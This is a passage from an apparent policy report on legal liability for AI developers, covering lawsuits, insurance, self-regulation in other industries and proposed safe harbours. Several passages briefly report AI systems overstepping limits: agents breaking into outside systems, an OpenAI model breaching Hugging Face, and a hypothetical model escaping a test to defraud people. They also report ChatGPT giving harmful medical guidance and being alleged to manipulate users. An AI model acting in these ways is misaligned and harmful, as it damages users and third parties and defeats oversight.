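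Plaintiffs in the seven suits of November 2025 similarly alleged that OpenAI had cut safety testing short and released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative, according to The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. So testing less doesn't protect a developer from being sued.

Wan's parents rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users can't override the spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance against giving regulated medical advice has lower authority. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build the guardrail she needed but used it for copyright instead.

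This is good evidence that OpenAI could have written a firmer rule, but weaker evidence that a careful company would have. A complete ban on discussing medication would also block useful answers, and OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. OpenAI says it has since withdrawn the model Wan used, but that doesn't address her parents' complaint about what the model told her.

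Companies can also use their published rules to defend themselves. OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's death partly on his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Whether a use is unauthorized depends on terms that OpenAI wrote. This argument might not persuade a jury if OpenAI failed to enforce those terms while ChatGPT kept talking to a suicidal teenager for months.

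Causation will probably be the hardest element to prove in all three cases. OpenAI can argue that Raine might have died anyway, and that nobody knows whether the police would have stopped the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Wan's parents have better physical evidence, since tests after her death found her medication at a fifth of the minimum effective level, but people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even when they take their medication.

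Damage is the easiest element of a claim to prove when somebody has died or been physically injured. It is harder to prove for users who claim that a chatbot made them dependent or delusional. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a case in which a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because the state's product liability law required a physical injury.

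### A lawsuit to stop development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models.

The nonprofits are relying on California's unfair competition law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating the state's policy of promoting safe frontier AI (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They also cite AB 316, the California law that bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy.

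Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. They also quote Elon Musk, who warned in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reported.

These statements make it awkward for either company to argue that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. But Amodei was estimating how AI in general might turn out, not admitting that Anthropic's next model will hurt Californians. The incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems are more useful evidence because they have already happened and the companies have described them in detail.

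The nonprofits must also show that they suffered a loss themselves. They say they diverted staff and money from other work to deal with the threat, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case about a health insurer. The order they want may be a bigger obstacle, because a judge would have to decide what counts as more capable and supervise five of the world's largest AI developers, and might well prefer to leave that to legislators. When a Hawaii resident tried to block ChatGPT there in 2025, OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

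Private plaintiffs can't win damages under this law, so the case threatens the companies' plans more than their finances. Some states want similar orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states that sued in October want to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models, though it didn't attribute the pause to the lawsuit.

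### Why a catastrophe may be harder to sue over

One of the October suits resembles the poisoned town's case on a smaller scale. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. North Carolina prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 because they thought the evidence was insufficient. Gates faces a lower standard of proof in civil court, but he still has to show that ChatGPT's help made a difference.

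The town would have a harder time than Gates, who at least knows whom he suspects. The townspeople might never identify the poisoner or learn which model helped. Courts also sometimes treat a criminal's deliberate act as breaking the link between an earlier mistake and the harm, especially if nobody could have foreseen the crime. The developer's published risk assessments would help the town here, because a company that has warned about poisonings cannot easily claim that one was unforeseeable. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will also decide the current cases about violent users, even though the plaintiffs in those cases generally know who committed the violence.

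No American court has decided a case in which an AI model contributed to mass casualties, and settlements like the one in Garcia set no precedent. A developer's lawyers therefore can't predict with much confidence that it would lose such a case. Even if it did lose, it could pay no more than its assets are worth.

About 56 of the suits against OpenAI seek compensation for individual deaths or injuries. If half succeeded and each cost OpenAI $10 million, the total would be $280 million. In the earlier example, a model had a 1% annual chance of causing $10 billion of harm to a town. If the town had only a one-in-four chance of winning in court, the developer's expected liability would be at most $25 million a year. These awards and probabilities are invented, but they suggest why a financially minded company might worry more about harm to individual users than about the much larger harm to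 the town.

### Can insurers make AI companies more careful?

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's disasters has a reason to prevent them. It could charge less to a developer that has a good biology filter, or refuse to cover a developer that lacks one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that this approach would work for many of the most serious AI risks, because it has worked badly for cyberattacks.

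Cyber insurers never had enough data, because companies mostly kept attacks secret unless the attackers stole personal information. The data insurers did have went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers so badly that they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and any insurer that asked for a proper inspection risked losing business to one that didn't. Most premiums therefore depended on a customer's revenue or industry, so companies got little reward for improving their security. The lawyers insurers sent to manage an incident sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because plaintiffs might obtain the records. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that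 AI insurers would likewise help their customers limit liability without making anyone safer. They think California was right to choose reporting rules first, since the reports could supply some of the missing data.

The comparison with cyber insurance fits a bank or a shop that uses a chatbot better than it fits a frontier developer. A cyber insurer may have thousands of customers and can't examine each one closely. An insurer covering five developers could send a team to each, but it would still have little data about catastrophes.

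In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) is more optimistic about frontier AI. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, but it didn't fund the research. He starts from moral hazard, which means that insurance can make people less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

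Trout thinks insurers have the most room to help where companies would otherwise take too little care, for instance because they couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster or are racing their competitors. He expects the benefit to be greatest for catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers. Whether insurers help in practice depends on which kinds of companies and risks they cover, what kind of insurers they are, and how they compete.

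The developer with $4 billion to lose shows why Trout wants to make insurance compulsory. Under strict liability, if an insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, full cover for the $10 billion disaster would cost $100 million a year without the filter and $50 million with it. The developer wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily, because its own expected loss is only $40 million. If the law required full cover, the developer would spend $30 million on the filter to save $50 million on its premium.

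But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the filter worked, it might charge $75 million with or without it, and the developer would save nothing by installing it. Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers would often be unable to tell, and METR's difficulties in assessing Anthropic's safeguards suggest that the objection has merit.

Trout therefore wants a narrow mandate that makes a few major developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialist insurer, which wouldn't have to relax its inspections to keep customers. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned jointly by the developers, so each would have a financial reason to want the others to be careful. He would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they cover, because the risk stays with that company. He thinks that a broad mandate with loose conditions would work less well, and that the specialist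 insurer is unlikely to appear without a law.

Trout notes that ordinary insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks of this kind. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. Specialist firms such as Trout's employer sell some cover for AI risks, but far too little for a disaster that costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

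Anthropic warned in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Athrappully's account of the nonprofits' complaint. Companies selling shares tend to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over risks they didn't disclose. Still, a compulsory policy could cover only part of a loss that large, and a government would probably end up paying for much of the rest.

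### Does this pressure explain the companies' support for laws?

The dates don't fit the shield claim very well in Anthropic's case. The company told Governor Newsom in August 2024 that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, two months before Garcia sued Character Technologies. The tracker's later counts suggest that Anthropic faced no product liability suits when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It may have worried about future claims, but SB 53 gave it no protection from them.

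OpenAI is under much more pressure, and the Illinois shield bill it supported in the spring of 2026 would have barely reduced it. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people and injured around two dozen, far fewer than the 100 deaths or serious injuries required for the shield to apply. The Raine and Wan families would also have kept their claims. If OpenAI wanted the shield, it must have had much larger future disasters in mind.

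The lawsuits give OpenAI a better reason to want uniform national rules. Judges in nine states could each order different changes to its products or research. After Florida's request, a spokesperson said the company wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". A federal safety law might persuade some judges to leave oversight of frontier research to the regulator. But the FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, would leave generally applicable laws in force, so the states could probably still sue OpenAI for misleading consumers, and the families could still sue it for negligence.

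## Other industries: what self-regulation and liability shields did to safety

AI lawsuits are too recent to show whether liability makes developers more careful, and no frontier developer has yet operated under a liability shield. Chemical companies, nuclear operators, aircraft makers and doctors have worked under similar arrangements long enough for researchers to try to measure the effects. Some of the results fit the economic theory poorly, and the studies don't all agree.

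### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for other firms' accidents. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices.

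The codes required companies to take certain actions but not to achieve particular results. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but chose its own target. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Members graded themselves every year, with no requirement for an outside check. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

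King and Lenox could test the programme because federal law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and later grew to 160, and its members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that estimate.

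Companies that polluted more than was typical for their line of business were more likely to be members. After joining, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members cleaned up faster than before while members continued at their old pace.

The finding that members did worse is uncertain. When King and Lenox looked at whether firms changed after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though few firms had joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The data cover emissions rather than accidents, because accidents like Bhopal are too rare to compare. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme didn't make its members improve faster than other firms. It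 may still have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

King and Lenox also suggested a legal motive for joining, similar to the shield claim. A member accused of causing environmental damage could show that it had followed accepted practice and so hadn't been negligent. This fits the finding that dirty firms joined, but those firms also had the most to learn from the others, and their study had no data on lawsuits.

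AI safety frameworks are fairly similar, since developers also choose their own targets. California can at least fine a developer for breaking its framework, whereas the chemical association never fined its members. But AI has no equivalent of the emissions reports. If every developer had to publish how often its model helped with a fixed set of dangerous requests, researchers could repeat this study on the companies that signed the White House Accord. Without such figures, a signature is weak evidence of safety, and careless companies may be the most eager to sign.

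Responsible Care did change, but only after about thirteen years and an embarrassing study. In 2002 an industry representative told Duke University's student newspaper that a new management system had replaced the codes, and that members had a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King's research had a direct role in the reform, according to a federal report he cites in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business).

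### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies also had a shared reputation to protect. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged in a 1994 book that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

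Every American nuclear operator joined, so this case study has no non-members to compare them with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from those rules and how much from self-regulation.

Operators had clearer reasons to take the grades seriously. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then inspect the plant itself, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". INPO also lets chief executives see how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer has used the ratings in setting premiums, which is close to what Trout wants for AI developers.

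Operators also had less to lose by being careful than AI developers do. Most sold electricity at regulated prices to customers who couldn't switch suppliers, whereas AI developers compete for users.

Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. Only a few companies develop it, and Trout argues that "an AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of all of them. Inspectors can also study the many small failures at nuclear plants without waiting for another meltdown. Incidents in which AI agents break into outside systems could serve the same purpose if companies reported every one.

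An AI version of INPO would have no regulator equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to call. The US government did force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, but not under a standard that other companies could follow. The AI body's inspectors would also know less about what makes a model safe than nuclear engineers know about what makes a reactor safe.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant reports confidential, which probably makes operators more candid. If AI developers copied that arrangement, people harmed by an AI system might find it harder to learn what inspectors had told the company.

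### Old aeroplanes and a hard cutoff

The best natural experiment on a liability shield appears to show that shields make people safer. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft were 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found that accidents became less likely after liability ended.

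A change in liability normally affects both the company and its customers, and researchers can't separate the two effects. Here the manufacturers had designed and built the planes decades earlier and could do little to change them. But an owner who crashed could no longer sue the manufacturer, and so had more reason to avoid crashing.

In the study's 2008 working paper, Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, a total of 367,176 aircraft-years. After allowing for a plane's age, model and year of manufacture, they estimated that losing the right to sue reduced the chance of an accident by about 11%. The published estimate was 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

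To check this, they also looked only at planes that reached 18 after the law passed, since most of the fleet was already older than that, and again found a fall of 11% to 12%. When they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared. They also compared 17-year-old planes with 19-year-old ones and found a fall of about 15%, but it wasn't statistically significant.

Pilots seem to have become more careful. They flew much less at night, and owners retired old planes sooner. To check for other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, because a sudden storm should hit careful and careless pilots about equally. After the law, pilots of the older planes in these accidents were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed flight plans and had a recent inspection.

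The result is weaker for serious accidents. When Helland and Tabarrok split the accidents by severity, only minor accidents fell. The estimate implied that nearly all of these had disappeared, an effect they considered too large. They also calculated that an 11% reduction would mean about 58 fewer deaths a year, but this assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as the rest, which the split doesn't support.

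Liability may have made flying more dangerous in another way before 1994. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They argue that this cut sales of new planes by 90% and left people flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some people built their own planes instead, and those crash more often. Recession and high interest rates also hurt sales in the early 1980s, so liability may not explain the whole drop.

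Neither study applies well to the poisoned town. Pilots can stay on the ground in bad weather, but the townspeople can't make a stranger's AI model safer, so losing the right to sue would only make them poorer. Pilots' associations lobbied for the 1994 law to keep manufacturers in business, but the townspeople would get no comparable benefit in return for giving up that right.

Aircraft manufacturers were also in a different position from AI developers that run models on their own computers. Those developers can replace a filter at any time, so a liability shield could make them less careful with models already in use. A developer that lets people download its model is more like the maker of an old plane, since it can't recall the copies. Even then, a company that knew its liability would end after a few years might take less care before release. The aircraft study can't show whether manufacturers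 took less care with planes they designed after 1994.

The result may apply better to businesses that use AI agents. A hospital that couldn't sue the developer would have more reason to check an agent's work before it reached a patient. Nelson and Drews's home-built planes may also have a counterpart in downloadable models with weaker safeguards, which people might turn to if liability made the leading models too expensive or restricted. But a new plane is usually safer than an old one, while a new AI model may be more dangerous because it can do more.

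### Doctors who follow the guidelines

Safe harbours for doctors are closer to what AI companies might get, because a doctor has to meet a standard to be protected. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 266 closed malpractice claims in Oregon from 2002 to 2009 and found that such a rule would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in only 1% of them.

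That is about three claims. The rule would probably have turned another 14 claims against doctors who hadn't followed the guidelines, according to KevinMD (2014), a medical blog. In 41 cases, patients wouldn't have been harmed if doctors had followed the guidelines.

The effect was small partly because few claims involved a situation covered by a guideline. AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the work, gives a larger total of 907 claims, of which only 133 had an applicable guideline (*Carilion Medical Center*, a page of project summaries). A doctor who followed a good guideline would also often have won without a safe harbour. The agency put the likely saving at $4 million for 2008, before the cost of running the scheme.

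The Oregon researchers examined old files, so they couldn't observe whether the rule would have changed how doctors behaved. In a survey of more than 2,000 health care providers, 82% agreed that a safe harbour would make them follow guidelines more closely. That's encouraging, but respondents who would benefit from legal protection have a reason to say it would improve their work.

From 1992, Maine let doctors in four specialties use compliance with official guidelines as an affirmative defence. Patients couldn't use a doctor's failure to comply unless the doctor raised the guideline first. *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016) reports that take-up ranged from 58% of anaesthetists to 90% of obstetricians and gynaecologists. Yet in eight years no doctor used the defence in court, and the legislature let the scheme lapse.

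Maine's guidelines covered very few of the situations that led to lawsuits. Defence lawyers also worried that a jury would dislike a doctor who seemed to be working from a checklist. The guidelines were partly meant to reduce unnecessary tests, such as neck X-rays for accident victims with no symptoms. GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995), a report by Congress's auditors, could not determine whether they had done so, partly because the main insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems.

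An AI safe harbour could affect a much larger share of claims than the 1% reported for Oregon. Medical guidelines are narrow, so they protect few defendants, and many rest on clinical trials. Illinois SB 3444 relied instead on the developer's own safety protocol, regardless of the kind of disaster that followed. A broad and vague standard could protect nearly all defendants, including careless ones.

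### Ohio's safe harbour for data security

Ohio has a law that looks more like the AI proposals. Jones Day's *Ohio Adopts Safe Harbor for Businesses* (2018) explains that, since November 2, 2018, a business sued over a data breach has had an affirmative defence to certain tort claims if its cybersecurity programme met recognised industry standards. Blank Rome's *Ohio's Data Protection Act* says the business must prove that it met all the law's requirements. The recognised standards include one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and when a standard changes, businesses must update their programmes to keep the defence.

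This avoids the worst feature of SB 3444, because the company being sued doesn't write the standard. It also partly solves the problem of a fixed list of precautions that nobody updates. But compliance is voluntary, so a business that ignores the standards only gives up the defence.

There doesn't seem to be a published study of whether the law reduced breaches or made businesses spend more on security. Early legal commentary could only predict its effects. For example, *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis from Cleveland State University, has a section on what the law was likely to achieve.

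The effect of Ohio's law on security would be hard to measure. A researcher could compare Ohio with its neighbours, but many businesses operate in several states and use the same security everywhere. A business that improves its security may also notice breaches it would once have missed, so reported breaches could rise even as actual breaches fell. After eight years, the law shows that a legislature can base a safe harbour on outside standards, but not that doing so makes anyone safer.

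For AI, the larger obstacle is that the standards don't exist yet. Security experts had spent decades developing theirs and had thousands of attacks to learn from. If an agency were asked today to list the precautions that stop a model from helping a poisoner, it would have to rely heavily on documents written by AI developers.

### Why the results differ

| Case | Mature standards? | Can outsiders see compliance? | Do victims control the risk? | Frequent harms? |
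|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Partly | Emissions, but not most practices | No | Emissions yes, disasters no |
| INPO | Yes | The regulator can, the public mostly can't | No | Near misses yes, disasters no |
| Small aircraft | Yes | Mostly | Often, as pilots | Yes |
| Oregon doctors | For some treatments | Yes, from medical records | Rarely | Yes |
| Ohio data security | Yes | With an audit | Rarely | Yes |
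| Catastrophic AI risk | No | Partly | No | No |

Self-regulation seems to have worked better at INPO than under Responsible Care, and the most likely explanation is that only INPO had outside inspectors and a regulator behind it. King and Lenox reached much the same conclusion. But some of the contrast may come from how the two programmes were studied. King and Lenox put Responsible Care through a tough statistical test, and INPO might look less impressive if researchers could find a comparison group for it.

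The aircraft study and the theory that liability prevents accidents can both be right. Shavell's theory is mostly about the care that injurers take, while Helland and Tabarrok measured the care taken by potential victims. In Oregon the effect was small because the shield rarely applied, so the result doesn't show that shields are harmless.

None of these studies measured the case that matters most for AI, in which a company that is still making safety decisions is freed from liability to strangers who can't protect themselves. New state laws probably won't provide that evidence either. Illinois will require audits and California won't, but the same developers sell the same models in both states, so a safety improvement in one would show up in the other.

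## Safe-harbour proposals: what protection in exchange for what proof

Other industries offer no close precedent for protecting AI developers from lawsuits, so legislators have to judge each proposal mostly by how much protection a developer gets and what it has to prove to get it.

Protection ranges from a smaller fine for a developer that reports its own violation, through a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care and an affirmative defence, to immunity.

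The easiest proof for a developer to supply is a document on its website. An outside audit is harder to fake, but it can go out of date as soon as the developer changes its model. The most demanding proof is continuing verification by a body that can withdraw its certificate. Illinois SB 3444 offered something close to immunity for little more than published documents, which is a bad exchange, as the earlier arithmetic shows.

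### One lawsuit, two claims

Suppose the developer's biology filter passed its tests in January. In March an engineer changed the filter and nobody reran the tests. In April a poisoner got past it, and 300 people in the town fell ill. A doctor treating one of them asked the same model for the right dose of an antidote. The model gave a dose ten times too high, and the patient got much worse.

The proposals would change the townspeople's negligence claim over the poisoning quite differently from the patient's claim over the overdose.

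### Ball's private regulators

Dean Ball, the policy writer who doubted that broad tort liability would suit software, proposed an alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards, certify developers and audit them once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would not be liable in tort for harm caused by other people's misuse of their models.

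The developer would answer the poisoning claim by showing its certificate. The townspeople could then win only by proving that the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Forgetting to rerun a test is probably ordinary carelessness, so they would probably lose. They would have a much better chance if the engineers had known that the new filter missed common toxins.

The overdose claim would go ahead as usual, because the doctor wasn't misusing the model. Ball would also keep developers liable for harm from their own use of their models. His example is a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, which is fairly close to what happened the following year, when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face.

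### How SB 813 lost its shield

No legislature has enacted Ball's plan, but California considered a similar bill, SB 813. Its sponsor, Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The March 2025 version gave a developer an affirmative defence to both claims if its certificate was valid when the injury happened, unless its misconduct was intentional. This protection was broader than in Ball's plan, which excluded reckless developers and covered only misuse.

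The proposal also protected businesses that used certified products. The California Senate Judiciary Committee imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts cars using it on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family couldn't have recovered anything from either the company or the software's developer.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that covered only developers. The townspeople could have overcome this presumption with evidence that the court found contrary to it, and the engineer's testimony about the skipped tests might well have been enough.

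Later versions dropped the presumption too. By July 2026, the bill would have created a commission to write minimum standards and a more demanding "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), omits the commission and the advanced standard. It requires a state agency to designate expert auditors, called independent verification organizations.

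Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, along with AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register. The CBS News headline "California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments" is misleading, because SB 813 states that developers don't have to hire an auditor.

If a developer has been audited under a standard identified through the law, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests courts may count an audit in a developer's favour. An audit could also help the town, for instance if the auditor had told the developer in January to retest the filter after every change.

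The clause probably changes little. When the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the original shield, they pointed out that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards. The state also has to publish its criteria for designating auditors before any can qualify, and an executive order moved the deadline for publishing them from January 2028 to May 1, 2027.

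### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, which would affect only the overdose claim. It would give developers immunity for errors their products make when licensed professionals use them to serve clients. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* argues that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly.

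To get immunity, the developer would have to publish two documents before releasing the model: a model card, which describes its training data, test results and limitations, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape its behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training. The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to tell doctors about the model's known limitations.

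If the developer had done all this and hadn't been reckless, a judge would dismiss the patient's claim against it. The patient could still sue the doctor. The poisoning claim wouldn't change, because the poisoner wasn't a professional serving a client.

The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new problem. Suppose it had known for 45 days that the model sometimes multiplied doses by ten, and hadn't warned anybody. It would lose its immunity if the missing warning caused the overdose. But the 30 days start only when the developer discovers the problem, so a developer that avoids looking for problems may be safer in court.

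This is a better bargain than SB 3444 because the disclosures are detailed and a doctor can act on them. Like the pilots of old planes, the doctor loses some legal protection but may be able to take more care, though here the patient also bears the risk. The standard for the model card is a weak point, because the card only has to be as rigorous as those of other companies. If the whole industry published poor cards, a poor card would be enough.

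PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still before the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Protection for people who test the models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbours mainly for auditors and independent researchers. Its co-authors include Ball, who wants to shield developers from some lawsuits, and Gabriel Weil, who wants strict liability, though listed authors may not agree with every claim in the paper.

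Suppose a researcher had tested the filter in late March and found that it missed a family of toxins. If her tests broke the developer's usage rules, she might have lost her account or faced a lawsuit for publishing the results. The proposed safe harbour would have protected her from both if she had tested in good faith, disclosed the problem responsibly and not misused sensitive information. A developer could promise most of this protection in a contract without waiting for a new law.

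The developer would get no protection from either claim. The researcher's report would also help the townspeople show that the developer knew about the gap before the poisoning.

Brundage and colleagues also see a case for protecting auditors, who may refuse the riskiest work if one lawsuit could ruin them. But they warn against a liability gap in which nobody has to pay. If the developer were immune because an auditor had approved its filter, and the auditor were immune too, the town could sue only the poisoner.

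They write only that any liability shield for developers should be very narrow, and that the best case for one is deliberate misuse that developers couldn't plausibly have prevented even by following best practices. Such a shield would add little to negligence law, under which a developer that took every reasonable precaution shouldn't be liable anyway, but it could save the developer an expensive trial.

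### Texas's defence

Texas already has a defence linked to a recognised safety standard. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system intended to encourage crime. The state attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. If the company fixes it, documents the repair and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, it pays no penalty. Otherwise, it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, or up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

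If the attorney general does sue, the court presumes that the company took reasonable care, whether or not the company has done anything to show it. The company also has a defence if it discovered its own violation in certain ways, such as by testing its system. An internal review counts if the company substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Following the framework without discovering the violation isn't enough, but the clause doesn't require the company to report or fix what it finds.

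None of this would affect either claim. The law gives private citizens no right to sue, and its defences apply to actions by the attorney general, so negligence cases should go ahead as before. The attorney general probably couldn't bring a case over the poisoning under this law either, because the developer never intended to encourage a crime.

Texas's complaint portal wasn't yet running nearly five months after the state's AI law took effect, according to Mondaq's *Texas' AI Law Is Now In Effect* (2026). Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reported that the state later sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety under its general consumer protection law. The AI law's defences don't cover that kind of case.

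| Proposal | What the developer gets | What it has to prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | Protection from claims over users' misuse, unless it was at least grossly negligent | Yearly audits and a certificate that can be withdrawn | Proposal only |
| SB 813, first version | Affirmative defence to injury claims, unless it intended harm | A certificate that can be withdrawn | Replaced |
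| SB 813, final version | An audit that counts as evidence | A voluntary audit | Signed September 2026; auditor criteria due May 2027 |
| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional use, unless it was reckless | Published and updated documents | In a Senate committee |
| Brundage and colleagues | Nothing; researchers and auditors get protection | Good-faith testing and responsible disclosure | Recommendation only |
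| Texas | Defences against state penalties | A timely fix, or its own discovery of the violation | In force |

### The case for a bargain

Under current law, the first detailed standards for AI safety may come from whichever cases happen to reach a jury. Ball worries that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months while they compete with China. With a certificate, a developer would know before release what it had to do. Negligence law also gives a developer little incentive to add a filter if it doubts a court would expect one, and certification could make up for that.

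Experts could also write the standards before anyone is harmed. The academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 argued that independent specialists could keep up with AI better than a government agency could. Ball wants several private bodies so that, for example, one could specialise in models that anyone can download.

A safe harbour might also stop developers from avoiding tests whose results plaintiffs could later use against them, because developers would have to run any test the certificate requires to get protection. This is probably the best argument for a safe harbour, but it depends on which misconduct the law excludes from protection. The Senate committee noted that if companies lose protection only for intentional harm, they have a reason not to examine a certified product too closely.

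Legislators could also reward developers that do more than the legal minimum. Every covered company has to be able to meet a mandate, but an optional standard can be stricter. The advanced standard in the 2026 draft of SB 813 could have served this purpose if the legislature had attached some protection to it.

Ball also objects to making developers liable for what their users do. Victims of telephone fraud, for instance, can't sue the phone company. He expects lawyers to pursue whichever company has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on Anthropic's model. If Manus hurt somebody, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it had done little wrong.

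The telephone comparison is weaker for the poisoning claim. A phone company doesn't help callers plan crimes, and it can't train a phone line to refuse requests. Anthropic made much the same point in 2024 with its comparison to laptop makers.

### The case against

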